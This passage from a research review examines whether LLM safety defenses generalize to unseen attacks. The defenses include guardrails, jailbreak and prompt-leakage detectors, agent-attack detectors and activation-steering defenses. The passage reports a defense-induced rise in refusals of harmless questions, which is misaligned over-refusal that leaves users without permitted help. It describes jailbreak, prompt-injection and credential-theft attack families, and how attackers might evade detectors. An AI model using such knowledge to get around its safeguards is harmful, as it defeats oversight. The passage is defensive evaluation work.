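Qwen3Guard's drop is real, since it caught nine in ten harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of both, so its reported drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The finding that every guardrail did substantially worse on new attacks therefore doesn't hold once we count only harmful prompts.

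A small drop isn't necessarily a good sign. A guardrail that flagged prompts at random would show no drop, and the two guardrails with the smallest drops also made errors on more than a third of harmless prompts. Young suggests these two may be better choices where a company expects new attacks. But Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B looks better than either, because it caught nearly as many new attacks with about a third as many errors on harmless prompts.

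Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B blocked 50% of harmful prompts, allowed 12.5%, and gave no clear verdict on the other 37.5%. In 11% of all its responses, it answered the prompt instead of judging it. Its miss rate in use would depend heavily on whether the service blocks or forwards a request when the guardrail gives no clear verdict.

### Does training exposure explain the drop?

Young suggests that developers may have trained their guardrails on the public prompts, but acknowledges the data can't prove it. The two sets differ in several other ways. Most of the new prompts use a professional pretext, such as academic research or a corporate security review, while many of the public ones ask for something harmful outright. The pretext could cause a guardrail to fail on the new prompts even if it was never trained on the public ones.

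Some of the new prompts are also not clearly harmful. One asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), a question an honest employee might ask. The people who labeled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but a guardrail's developer could still have classified some prompts differently. The ten guardrails misclassified an average of 97% of the prompts with a business pretext, and some of those errors may be disagreements about which prompts to block.

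The guardrails also often failed on public attacks, making errors on 57% of jailbreaks from one public collection and 55% from another. Across the whole test, 291 prompts defeated at least seven of the ten guardrails. Only 145 of all the prompts tested were new, so at least half of those 291 were public.

The new set has only 145 prompts. Young gives a margin of error of about 8 points, but this covers only uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Research and business pretexts account for 75 of the prompts, and each remaining category has about ten, so the set contains fewer than ten kinds of attack. Young also acknowledges that the set may be biased toward attacks the author expected to succeed.

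A tester could separate these explanations by writing new requests as blunt as the public ones and by adding a business pretext to published ones. If Qwen3Guard caught the new blunt requests but missed the published ones with a pretext, the pretext would explain the drop better than training exposure would. Fomin's held-out datasets had the same ambiguity.

Young varied the instructions given to each guardrail. Qwen3Guard's accuracy changed by only one point across seven versions, which Young takes as evidence that it understands harm rather than matching patterns. But nine-tenths of the test prompts were public, so the result shows only that the guardrail is stable on prompts it already handles well.

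### Updating a filter after one example

A developer can also accept that some new attacks will succeed at first and try to block similar ones quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied this approach in *Rapid Response*. Their strongest method takes one example of each attack strategy, uses a language model to generate many similar attacks, and retrains an input filter on them. Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 for those strategies and more than 15 on an out-of-distribution set of attacks.

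That set imitated attackers who modify a known attack once a defense blocks it, so it consisted of variants of strategies the filter already had examples of. The result therefore covers new operators or combinations within known families, but it doesn't show how the updated filter would perform against a family it had no examples of.

The gap between the two factors also looks small or large depending on how we compare them. If both sets had the same success rate before the update, the 15-fold reduction removes 93% of successes with the variants and the 240-fold reduction removes 99.6% with the original strategies, so retention is about 0.94. But the variants would succeed 16 times as often as the original strategies. If half of all attempts succeeded before the update, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts after it would have about a 4% chance of at least one success with an original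 strategy and a 49% chance with a variant.

Tests of a rapid update should also include attack families that it doesn't target, because Tehabsim and colleagues found that adding one family to a defense can weaken it against others.

### Seven held-out families of attacks on AI agents

King and colleagues ran an ordinary test and a held-out test on the same data. They recorded 4,047 sessions in which an AI agent used software tools, some of which an attacker had tampered with or supplied with malicious text. Each session has an application record, which contains the user's request, the tool descriptions and the agent's messages, and a system record, which contains the requests that the agent's programs made to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to a server. A tool that secretly copies a password may leave no trace in the application record, but it has to open the password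 file.

The attacks fall into seven families: running injected commands, stealing credentials, prompt injection, following planted instructions to write files, exhausting the machine's resources, persisting across sessions, and tampering with a tool's stated input format. The ordinary test split the sessions into five parts, with every family in both the training and test data. The held-out test left one family out of the training data at a time.

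King and colleagues tested ten detectors. AdaBoost and XGBoost are sets of decision trees, and TabPFN and TabICL are pretrained models for tables of numbers. The three Qwen3 models judged written summaries of the sessions after seeing 14 labeled examples, without further training. King and colleagues fine-tuned the last three models in the table. The scores are average AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

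| Detector | Application record, ordinary | Application record, held out | System record, ordinary | System record, held out | Both records, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.872 | 0.689 | 0.905 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.922 | 0.703 | 0.931 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.933 | 0.633 | 0.952 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.932 | 0.636 | 0.947 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.783 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
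| Qwen3-80B | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.781 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.724 | 0.672 | 0.755 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.916 | 0.713 | 0.976 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.919 | 0.722 | 0.967 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.925 | 0.688 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

The type of record affected how well detection carried over to held-out attacks. With the application record, TabPFN kept about 31% of its margin above chance, which fell from 0.433 to 0.133. With the system record, Llama-3.1-8B kept about 88% of its margin. The Qwen3 judges' performance dropped only slightly because they had learned little from the labeled sessions. Qwen3-235B ranked held-out attacks less well than XGBoost when both used the two records together.

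The ordinary test would also have led a developer to choose the wrong setup for three of the ten detectors. All ten scored best on that test with both records, but these three did better on the held-out test with the system record alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding the application record raised the ordinary score from 0.977 to 0.984 but lowered the held-out score by 0.131.

Labeled examples from other attack families seem to help. With both records, the Qwen3 judges scored 8 to 21 points higher on held-out families when given examples from the remaining families than when given none.

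The missing family accounts for only part of the drop between the tests. In the held-out test, King and colleagues also held out the harmless sessions that used the same tools as the held-out attacks. They didn't do this in the ordinary test, so a detector could have learned what a particular tool's sessions usually look like. Holding out the harmless sessions makes the test more realistic, but the result then combines the effects of new attacks and new sources.

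The scores also depend on what counts as an attack. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the attack had a visible effect. When they also counted sessions in which the agent had loaded a malicious tool or text without any visible effect, Llama-3.1-8B's held-out score with the system record fell from 0.922 to 0.752. Their main definition is reasonable for catching attacks in progress, but the lower figure is the relevant one for a company that wants to find malicious tools before they act.

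For some detectors, the average score is enough to test the null hypothesis of no gain. An AUC can't exceed 1, so if the average over seven families is above about 0.86, at most one family can be at or below 0.5. The sign-flip test then gives a p-value of at most 2/128, or 0.016. Four of the ten detectors reach that average with at least one choice of record. However, King and colleagues tried 30 combinations of detector and record. A Bonferroni correction for 30 tests requires a p-value below 0.002, and a sign-flip test on seven families can't produce one that low.

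King and colleagues also tested some detectors on 592 sessions from a different agent, using attack families the detectors had trained on. XGBoost scored 0.842 with both records, but TabPFN fell to 0.662. The researchers traced most of TabPFN's drop to one feature, the number of temporary files. The original agent's software created such files in every session, while the new agent often created none. TabPFN had handled new attack families better than XGBoost, so a detector that does well on new families can still do poorly on new software.

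### A detector whose advantage depends on one setting

Some automated jailbreaks append text to a harmful request and optimize it until the chatbot complies. Early versions looked like gibberish, which a filter could catch by measuring perplexity, or how improbable the text is according to a language model. Newer versions read more naturally. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) instead looks for a lasting rise in the uncertainty of the model's predictions of the next word or word fragment.

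Their detector measures this uncertainty (the entropy) at every token, a word or piece of a word. It subtracts the typical value for the chatbot's own instructions, divides by the typical spread, and calls the result Z. It then keeps a running total W:

W(t) = max[0, W(t − 1) + Z(t) − k]

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. At each token it subtracts a constant k, an allowance that keeps small fluctuations from building up. The standard choice is k = 0. At k = −0.5, the formula adds half a unit at every token, so W also tends to grow with the length of the prompt.

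Alshaalan and Rodrigues used 1,012 attacks from five automated methods and 1,012 harmless prompts with similar perplexity. Their detector's F1 score on six chatbots ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 in ordinary cross-validation at k = 0. The best perplexity filter for each chatbot, which finds the most improbable stretch of text, scored 0.74 to 0.83. They then left out one attack method at a time when choosing h, with three, four and all five methods. The table gives the average F1 on the omitted method.

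| Attack methods included | Entropy detector, k = −0.5 | Entropy detector, k = 0 | Best perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Four | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Five | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The entropy detector is slightly ahead of the perplexity filter at k = −0.5 and slightly behind it at k = 0. Both differences are at most 0.03, while the standard deviation of the detector's F1 across test rounds at k = −0.5 was about 0.15. The perplexity filter also had an advantage, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked its best window size separately for each round, after seeing the result. The data don't show that either method covers new attacks better. To claim an advantage at k = −0.5, a developer would have to fix that setting first and then test it on attack methods that weren't used to choose it.

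Much of the fall in F1 from about 0.8 to about 0.5 again comes from the mixture of attacks and harmless prompts rather than from a loss of protection. Suppose a detector catches 82% of attacks and flags 18% of harmless prompts. With 1,012 of each, its F1 is 0.82. With 200 attacks from one method and the same 1,012 harmless prompts, its F1 is 0.60, although both rates are unchanged.

AUC doesn't depend on the mixture, and at k = −0.5 it was 0.89 in cross-validation and 0.90 with methods held out. The similar values aren't evidence that learning carried over, because the detector doesn't learn from attacks. Leaving out a method changes only the threshold h, which doesn't affect AUC. A better comparison would give the catch rate and false-positive rate for each omitted method, once with h chosen on all five methods and once with h chosen on the other four.

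All five methods append optimized text to a request, so an evaluator could reasonably count them as one family. None of the attacks targeted this detector, although some targeted another safeguard, LLaMA Guard. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that an attacker might design text that keeps the entropy steady.

### A near-perfect result on four families

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports that AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract hidden instructions, caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from held-out families, with no false positives. The paper presents this result as evidence that AdvGuard generalizes beyond the attacks it was trained on.

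AdvGuard has two main parts. One is a text classifier that scores each query on its own. The other links each query to the most similar earlier query in the same session, if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rewording one request produces a large group of linked queries. When a group has at least 30 queries and its total similarity is unusually high, a small neural network uses the pattern of links to classify the group as a likely attack or not.

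The four families are iterative rewording, optimization against a substitute model, an attacking agent trained by reinforcement learning, and random mutation of prompts. They differ mainly in how they search for a successful query, but all of them send many related queries with the same goal, which is the pattern AdvGuard looks for. The neural network receives the strengths and arrangement of the links but not the wording, so a change in search method alone is unlikely to make it fail. An attack that succeeds in a few unrelated queries would be a harder test.

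In such an attack, the text classifier would have to work alone. When the researchers removed the other stages, it caught 69% of attack queries mixed into three sets of ordinary conversations and at least 95% on five other sets of attack prompts. Its training data covered a broad range of known extraction attempts, so a full holdout has to remove the attack family from that data as well as from the neural network's.

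The held-out result is also better than most of AdvGuard's other results. In the main test, the researchers mixed the same four attacks into five streams of harmless queries. AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of the attack queries and fell below 99.98% in 18 of the 20 combinations. It also flagged up to 3.4% of harmless queries. A detector shouldn't do better with less relevant training, so the held-out test was probably easier in some other way, such as its choice of harmless queries.

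Two of the attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, were also tested with an attacker who saw AdvGuard's refusals and revised later queries. Without a defense, they recovered the exact hidden instructions 73% to 95% of the time. With AdvGuard, they did so at most 1% of the time, though up to 9% of attempts produced a reply that contained the full instructions among other text. This is good evidence that AdvGuard works against attackers who react to refusals. The test didn't include an attacker who knows how AdvGuard links queries and designs a new attack family to avoid it.

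Four families are too few for the sign-flip test, so the researchers can make a strong claim only about these four attacks. For these attacks, they can reject the worst-case null at τ = 1% if the queries are independent. That is doubtful, because many of the queries are rewordings of each other.

### Which nulls the data reject

None of the held-out scores below comes from an attacker who optimized against the defense. Nasr and colleagues showed that such attackers can succeed much more often than static attacks. The scores use different measures, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows.

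| Defense | What was held out | Seen score | Unseen score | Attacks | Null the data could reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 145 new prompts; exposure to the public ones unknown | about 90% of harmful prompts caught | 29–36% | Static | No gain, for these prompts only |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | The same prompts | about 50% caught | 46–53% | Static | No gain, for these prompts only, with errors on a third of harmless prompts |
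| Llama-3.1-8B with the system record | Each of seven families of attacks on agents | AUC 0.977 | AUC 0.922 | Static | No gain, before correction for 30 combinations |
| Entropy detector, k = −0.5 | Each of five attack methods, from threshold setting only | AUC 0.89 | AUC 0.90 | Static | No gain, if the five methods count as separate families |
| AdvGuard | Each of four families of extraction attacks | 91.1–100% caught in the main test | 99.98% caught | Static, with a separate adaptive test on two families | Worst case at τ = 1%, for these four families only |

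## Why protection carries over to some unseen attacks and not others

Held-out tests have so far given very different results. Malware detectors trained on one attack gained no protection against another, while a jailbreak classifier caught nearly every example of some patterns left out of its training data, at least when similar patterns remained in the data. A developer who knew why could predict which new attacks a defense will stop. Researchers have offered three explanations, and each leads to a different prediction about held-out tests.

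| Explanation | Unseen attacks the defense should stop | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Attacks that closely resemble a training attack, whatever their family | Success rates that don't change with distance from the training attacks |
| Shared parts | Attacks built from techniques that appear in training, even in new combinations | Attacks that use only trained techniques and still succeed |
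| Separate mechanisms | Attacks that exploit the same weakness as a training attack | Protection that carries over between attacks on different weaknesses |

The prediction in the last row is circular unless the tester identifies the weaknesses without looking at whether protection carried over.

### Distance from the training attacks

Each training example may simply protect against prompts similar to it. *The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) models this idea by treating every prompt as a point in a space. A training prompt protects all points within a distance ε (epsilon) of it. The miss ratio is the share of test prompts that lie outside every protected neighborhood. For example, if 30 of 100 test prompts lie outside, the miss ratio is 0.3.

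In the game, an evaluator sends test prompts in rounds, and a trainer adds them to the training data after each round. Both can also transform prompts they already have, much as an attacker rewords an old jailbreak or a developer paraphrases training examples. The simplest version puts the prompts on a circle with a circumference of 1. The evaluator starts at 0 and moves by 1/5 each round, which gives five possible test prompts. The trainer can copy any of its prompts and shift the copies by 1/3 or 2/3, but can use only one of these shifts per round. With ε = 0.08, the game can go like this:

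| Round | Test prompt | Miss ratio | Trainer's response | Test prompts then protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Adds 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 1 | Adds 1/5, plus copies of 0 and 1/5 shifted by 2/3 | 0, 1/5, 3/5, 4/5 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 1 | Adds 2/5 | All five |
| 3 | 3/5 | 0 | None needed | All five |

The shifted copies are at 2/3 and 13/15. Each is 1/15 (about 0.067) from the nearest test prompt, which is less than ε. If ε were 1/15 or smaller, the copies would not protect any test prompts, and the trainer would have to wait for all five to arrive. If ε were larger than 2/15, a trainer who could use every shift at once would protect all five after seeing only the first.

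The result also depends on how closely the trainer's shifts match the evaluator's steps. If the evaluator had six prompts spaced 1/6 apart, shifts of 1/3 would land exactly on other test prompts. A trainer who used every shift would then need only two rounds, however small ε was. Extra training examples therefore help if the developer's way of making them resembles the attacker's operator, or if each example protects a wide area.

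One good test result can mislead even in this simple game. Suppose the trainer shifts a copy of 0 by 1/3 in round 0 and only adds the new test prompt in round 1. The copy protects 2/5, so the miss ratio is zero in round 2, although 3/5 and 4/5 are still unprotected.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the same effect of distance in real language models. They fine-tuned three models to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts and tested them on 2,999 others from the same collection, with ten replies per prompt. Another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. They measured the distance from each test prompt to the nearest training prompt using the numbers the original model computes when processing each prompt. The last two columns give the refusal levels at the two ends of the curve they fitted to refusal and distance.

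| Model | Average refusal before training | Average refusal after training | Near training prompts | Far from training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9% | 80.8% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 85.6% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 73.6% | 87% | 26% |

Wang and colleagues chose 2,615 of the 2,999 test prompts for their closeness to the training prompts, so the averages after training make the models look safer than they are on the whole collection. Refusal also declined gradually with distance from the training prompts. For Llama, the decline covered more than 40% of the full range of distances, so no single ε separates protected prompts from unprotected ones.

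The curves show refusal rates after training, not how much training increased them. The trained Llama refused 22% of the most distant prompts, below its average of 29.9% before any training. Those prompts may have been harder to refuse from the start, so a tester would need to compare refusal before and after training at each distance to measure how much protection is lost.

The result also depends on how distance is measured. For Mistral, allowing refusal to depend on distance improved a standard score of statistical fit by 3,667 points with one measure and by 6.7 with another. A tester who can choose the measure after seeing the results could probably make distance explain almost any result. All the test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the experiment shows that protection weakens with distance within that collection, but it doesn't test an attack family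 that was left out of training.

Protection based on distance can be stronger in one direction than the other. If one family's attacks vary widely and another's form a tight cluster among them, training on the varied family protects against the clustered one, but not the other way around. This could explain why the neural networks in the intrusion study caught unseen DDoS traffic after training on DoS, but missed most DoS traffic after training on DDoS.

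### Shared parts

A new attack can look unlike any training example and still reuse familiar techniques. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine "adversarial skills" from earlier ones. They used an automated pipeline to extract these skills from 32 attack papers published over two years and compress them into a sparse dictionary. Language models then wrote a readable description of each entry.

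A sparse dictionary represents each attack as a weighted sum of a few entries:

attack ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a skill, and most of the weights a are zero. A jailbreak that assigns the chatbot a role and asks for the answer in an unusual format might have only two nonzero weights.

Dabas and colleagues built a dictionary of skills from earlier attacks and used it to explain unseen ones. A dictionary built from the new attacks would have fit them by construction. They found that combinations of a few earlier skills explained the unseen attacks well, and that the explanations kept improving as the dictionary covered more skills. Training models on varied combinations of skills instead of individual attacks substantially improved robustness to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several messages, while refusals of harmless requests stayed low. They conclude that covering more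 skills matters, not just adding more data.

The steady improvement is weak evidence that many apparently new families are only new combinations of known operators. Adding entries to a dictionary can't make its best fit worse, so a larger dictionary should explain almost any text at least as well. Vague entries are another problem. Most jailbreaks disguise their purpose somehow, so an entry for "disguising the purpose" would fit attacks that have little else in common.

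A fairer test would freeze the dictionary on a certain date and use it to explain both later jailbreaks and harmless prompts of similar length and style. If it explained both equally well, its fit to the jailbreaks would not be evidence of anything specific to them. The tester could also remove one skill from training, along with every combination that includes it. If shared skills account for the protection, attacks that need the missing skill should then succeed more often than attacks that don't.

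A defense may fail on an attack that combines only familiar parts, as the ordinary network did with digits shifted in two directions. Training on combinations, as Dabas and colleagues did, is a sensible response. Their sample may also favor the hypothesis, because researchers build on one another's papers. An attacker who hasn't read those papers might reuse fewer known skills.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that operators combine predictably. They applied 13 transformations to prompts, such as requesting a certain answer format, and measured how each one changed the prompt's representation in seven language models. On average, a single scaling and a single shift explained 81% to 90% of the variation. For two pairs of transformations, multiplying the separate scalings predicted the scaling of the combination to within about 6%. However, the main analysis averaged the representations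 of all the words in a prompt at the model's first layer. Adding fixed text to a prompt roughly scales and shifts that average, whatever the text says, so the result may have little to do with how jailbreaks work.

### Separate mechanisms

Different attacks may also exploit unrelated weaknesses, so fixing one would not fix the others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for such differences inside language models. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. They trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the model's internal activity before it answered.

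An earlier version of the study, by Kirch, Field and Casper, gives detailed results for the model Gemma-7B. Each test set had equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Probe | Accuracy when training included every method | Mean accuracy on nine methods, each held out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93% | 64% |
| Small neural network | 87% | 59% |

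On held-out jailbreak methods, the linear probe lost about two thirds of its margin over guessing and the neural network lost about three quarters. Accuracy on some of those methods was worse than guessing. In the 2025 version, Kirch and colleagues tested five models and held out each of the ten most successful methods. Mean accuracy was typically below 70%, except on a Mistral model that, according to the paper, had no safety fine-tuning. They conclude that jailbreak methods exploit different features of prompts.

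Part of the drop probably has a simpler cause, which is that success rates differed widely between methods. On Gemma, one method succeeded 83% of the time and another 66%, while the median was 4%, so a probe could predict success fairly well just by recognizing the method. If the balanced data included all the successes and a random sample of the failures, a probe that did only this would be right about 78% of the time. In the held-out test, all the prompts came from one method and half of them succeeded, so recognizing the method didn't help. A better comparison would measure accuracy within each method, both when that method is included in training and when it is held out.

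Although the probes often failed to predict whether a new attack method would succeed, they did find features that influence whether the model complies. When the researchers used the neural-network probe to push Gemma's internal activity away from what the probe associated with success, compliance with harmful requests fell from 17% to 6%. With the linear probe, it fell only to 12%.

These probes separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones, but a defense that filters prompts only has to separate attacks from harmless prompts. Two jailbreaks that work through different mechanisms could both contain a recognizable harmful request. Fomin's probes for malicious prompts still did far better than chance on held-out datasets, so poor transfer between mechanisms doesn't rule out useful transfer in a detector.

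### A condition from learning theory

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) describes when training against one attack should help against another. It divides a classifier into a part h, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and a part g, which turns the features into a label. The variation at an input x is the largest distance between the features of any two attacked versions of x:

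variation at x = max ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

Here x′ and x″ are any two inputs the training attack can make from x. For example, if two noisy copies of a photograph have the features (1.8, 1.0) and (2.2, 1.3), the distance between those features is 0.5. This is the variation if no other pair is farther apart.

The paper's training method minimizes the average of the following sum over the training inputs:

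largest error under the training attack + λ × variation

Setting λ (lambda) to zero gives ordinary adversarial training, and a larger λ puts more weight on keeping the features stable. Low variation isn't enough by itself, because a network that gave every input the same features would have no variation but couldn't classify anything.

According to the paper's bound, reducing variation under the training attack can help against a new attack when there is an "expansion function", a rule that uses the variation under the training attack to set a ceiling on the variation under the new one. For instance, if the ceiling were three times the variation under the training attack, reducing that variation from 0.5 to 0.1 would lower the ceiling from 1.5 to 0.3.

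The text filter with a spelling corrector shows how this condition can fail. Ordinary misspellings cause no variation in its features, but look-alike characters may alter them a great deal. No such rule can derive a useful ceiling for look-alike characters from a variation of zero, so the filter's stability under misspellings doesn't assure that it will be stable under look-alike characters.

This makes the idea of separate mechanisms more precise, since a new attack can change features that the training attack doesn't. But it doesn't let a developer certify a defense against attacks in general, because the developer has to specify both the old attack and the new one to check whether an expansion function exists.

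### Adding attack families one at a time

A small experiment in *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives enough information to calculate retention. It used AlphaSteer, a defense that adjusts a language model's internal activity to make it refuse jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues trained AlphaSteer on one attack method, then on two, three and all six. The scores below measure how harmful Mistral-7B's answers were, so lower is better.

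| AlphaSteer trained on | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 |
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Training on GCG alone lowered the scores for the other five methods by an average of 26.7 points. Training on all six lowered them by 53.6 points, so GCG training alone achieved about half of that reduction (a retention of about 0.50). This suggests that at least some of the attacks share part of their mechanism.

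Training on more attack methods barely improved protection against the methods still left out. The average score for PAIR, TAP and FewShot was 32.8 after training on GCG and 29.6 after adding AutoDAN and GPTFuzz. It fell to 7.2 once training included PAIR, TAP and FewShot themselves. About half the protection therefore seems to apply to all the attacks, while the rest came only from training on the particular method or a closely related one.

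The part of the protection common to different attacks could simply be a greater tendency to refuse. With all six attack methods in training, AlphaSteer raised refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions from 1.7% to 25.6%. A tester would need this refusal rate for every row of the results to know how much of the improvement on unseen attacks came from refusing more of everything. Chen and colleagues also added the methods in only one order. PAIR and TAP are closely related, so training on PAIR first might have given much better protection against TAP, as the distance explanation predicts.

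### Training against a wider range of attacks

If new attacks succeed because they are far from the training examples or use skills those examples lack, a developer can try to train on more varied attacks. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this with two language models, an attacker and a defender, that train in turns. The attacker rewrites harmful requests and assigns each rewrite to one of 12 risk categories and one of 10 attack styles. It earns a larger reward for combinations that are rare among the stored attacks. Along with the new attacks, the defender trains on earlier ones that still appear dangerous, which keeps it from forgetting how to handle them.

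The grid's 120 cells combine risk categories with 10 attack styles. Only the styles are operators, because the risk categories describe the topic of a request. In the last 15 training steps, the attacker used 88% of the cells, compared with 46% for an earlier method called MAGIC, but it used many of them only rarely. Its attacks had an entropy (a measure of how evenly they were spread) of 3.457, equivalent to an even spread over about 32 cells, compared with 3.382, or about 29 cells, for MAGIC. The stored attacks that the defender could train on were more varied, equivalent to an even spread over about 74 cells.

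Yu and colleagues tested the defender on five automated attack methods that they call out-of-distribution. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attacks succeeded 44% to 75% of the time without the defense and 10% to 43% with it. But Yu and colleagues attribute the largest improvements to the defender's training on "neighbours" of these attacks. By their account, the results mostly concern new examples or new combinations of familiar operators, so they are weak evidence about new attack families.

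Another of their tests used attacks from outside the grid. Every training attack was a single message, so they tried attacks that spread a request over a conversation. For each of 158 harmful requests, an automated attacker tried ten strategies, and the attack counted as a success if any of them worked. The attack success rate fell from 94.9% to 79.1%. This is a real gain against a held-out family, unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of requests, but it is much too small to reject the worst-case null at any useful τ.

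MAGIC reached 85.4% in the same test. That is ten more successful requests than with DACE, a difference that could easily be due to chance if the results are independent. DACE also differs from MAGIC in both the variety reward and the stored attacks, so the comparison can't show how much each one helped.

The grid would make a stricter test easy to set up. The tester could remove one attack style from all 12 risk categories, retrain both models, and attack the defender with that style. Removing one cell would test only a new pairing of a known style with a known topic.

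### Training without any jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues developed a defense of their own that doesn't use jailbreak prompts in training. It works in a loop:

1. Record the language model's internal activity on plain harmful requests that it refuses.
2. Search for changes to this activity that strongly and consistently alter the model's behavior, favoring those that the current defense corrects least.
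3. Apply the changes to the recorded activity to simulate the states that a successful jailbreak might produce.
4. Train a small network to move the simulated states back toward refusal while leaving activity on harmless prompts alone.
5. Return to step 2 and look for changes that the improved network still fails to correct.

They tested it on the six attack methods in the table above. Since training included no jailbreaks, all six were held out. The average score fell from 59.7 to 5.3 on Mistral, from 14.9 to 4.0 on Llama-3-8B, and from 33.3 to 4.5 on Qwen2.5-7B. AlphaSteer did about as well on all three models, but it had been trained on the attacks. If we use AlphaSteer's results as the "seen" scores, retention on Mistral is about 1.

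This is a better test of new operators than DACE's five automated attacks. The scores fell for all six methods on each model, so the sign-flip test gives p = 1/64 if each method counts as a family. However, the defense raised the refusal rate on harmless but sensitive-sounding questions from 1.7% to 20.7% on Mistral, from 7.4% to 16.6% on Llama and from 4.6% to 23.3% on Qwen. The null hypothesis of no gain includes a false-positive limit, so whether these results reject it depends on how many such refusals the tester allows.

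Chen and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on Mistral, but only with GCG. The score rose from 7.1 to 12.6 when the attacker optimized against the defended model, and to 15.5 when the attacker could also use the steering network itself. Both adaptive scores are far below the undefended score of 63.3. The other five methods might improve more than GCG did if they were adapted to the defense.

To explain the results, Chen and colleagues measured how well the simulated states covered the states that real jailbreaks produce. For each attack method, they found the ten main directions in which the real states varied, then calculated how much of each simulated state lay along those directions and averaged the 20 highest values. Coverage rose during training as attack scores fell, and versions of the defense with lower coverage protected less well.

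That pattern fits the distance explanation, but many things change together during training, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it proves a cause. Comparing attack methods within one finished defense would be more informative. The methods with the highest coverage should lose the largest share of their undefended score. If they don't, coverage probably isn't what makes the defense work.
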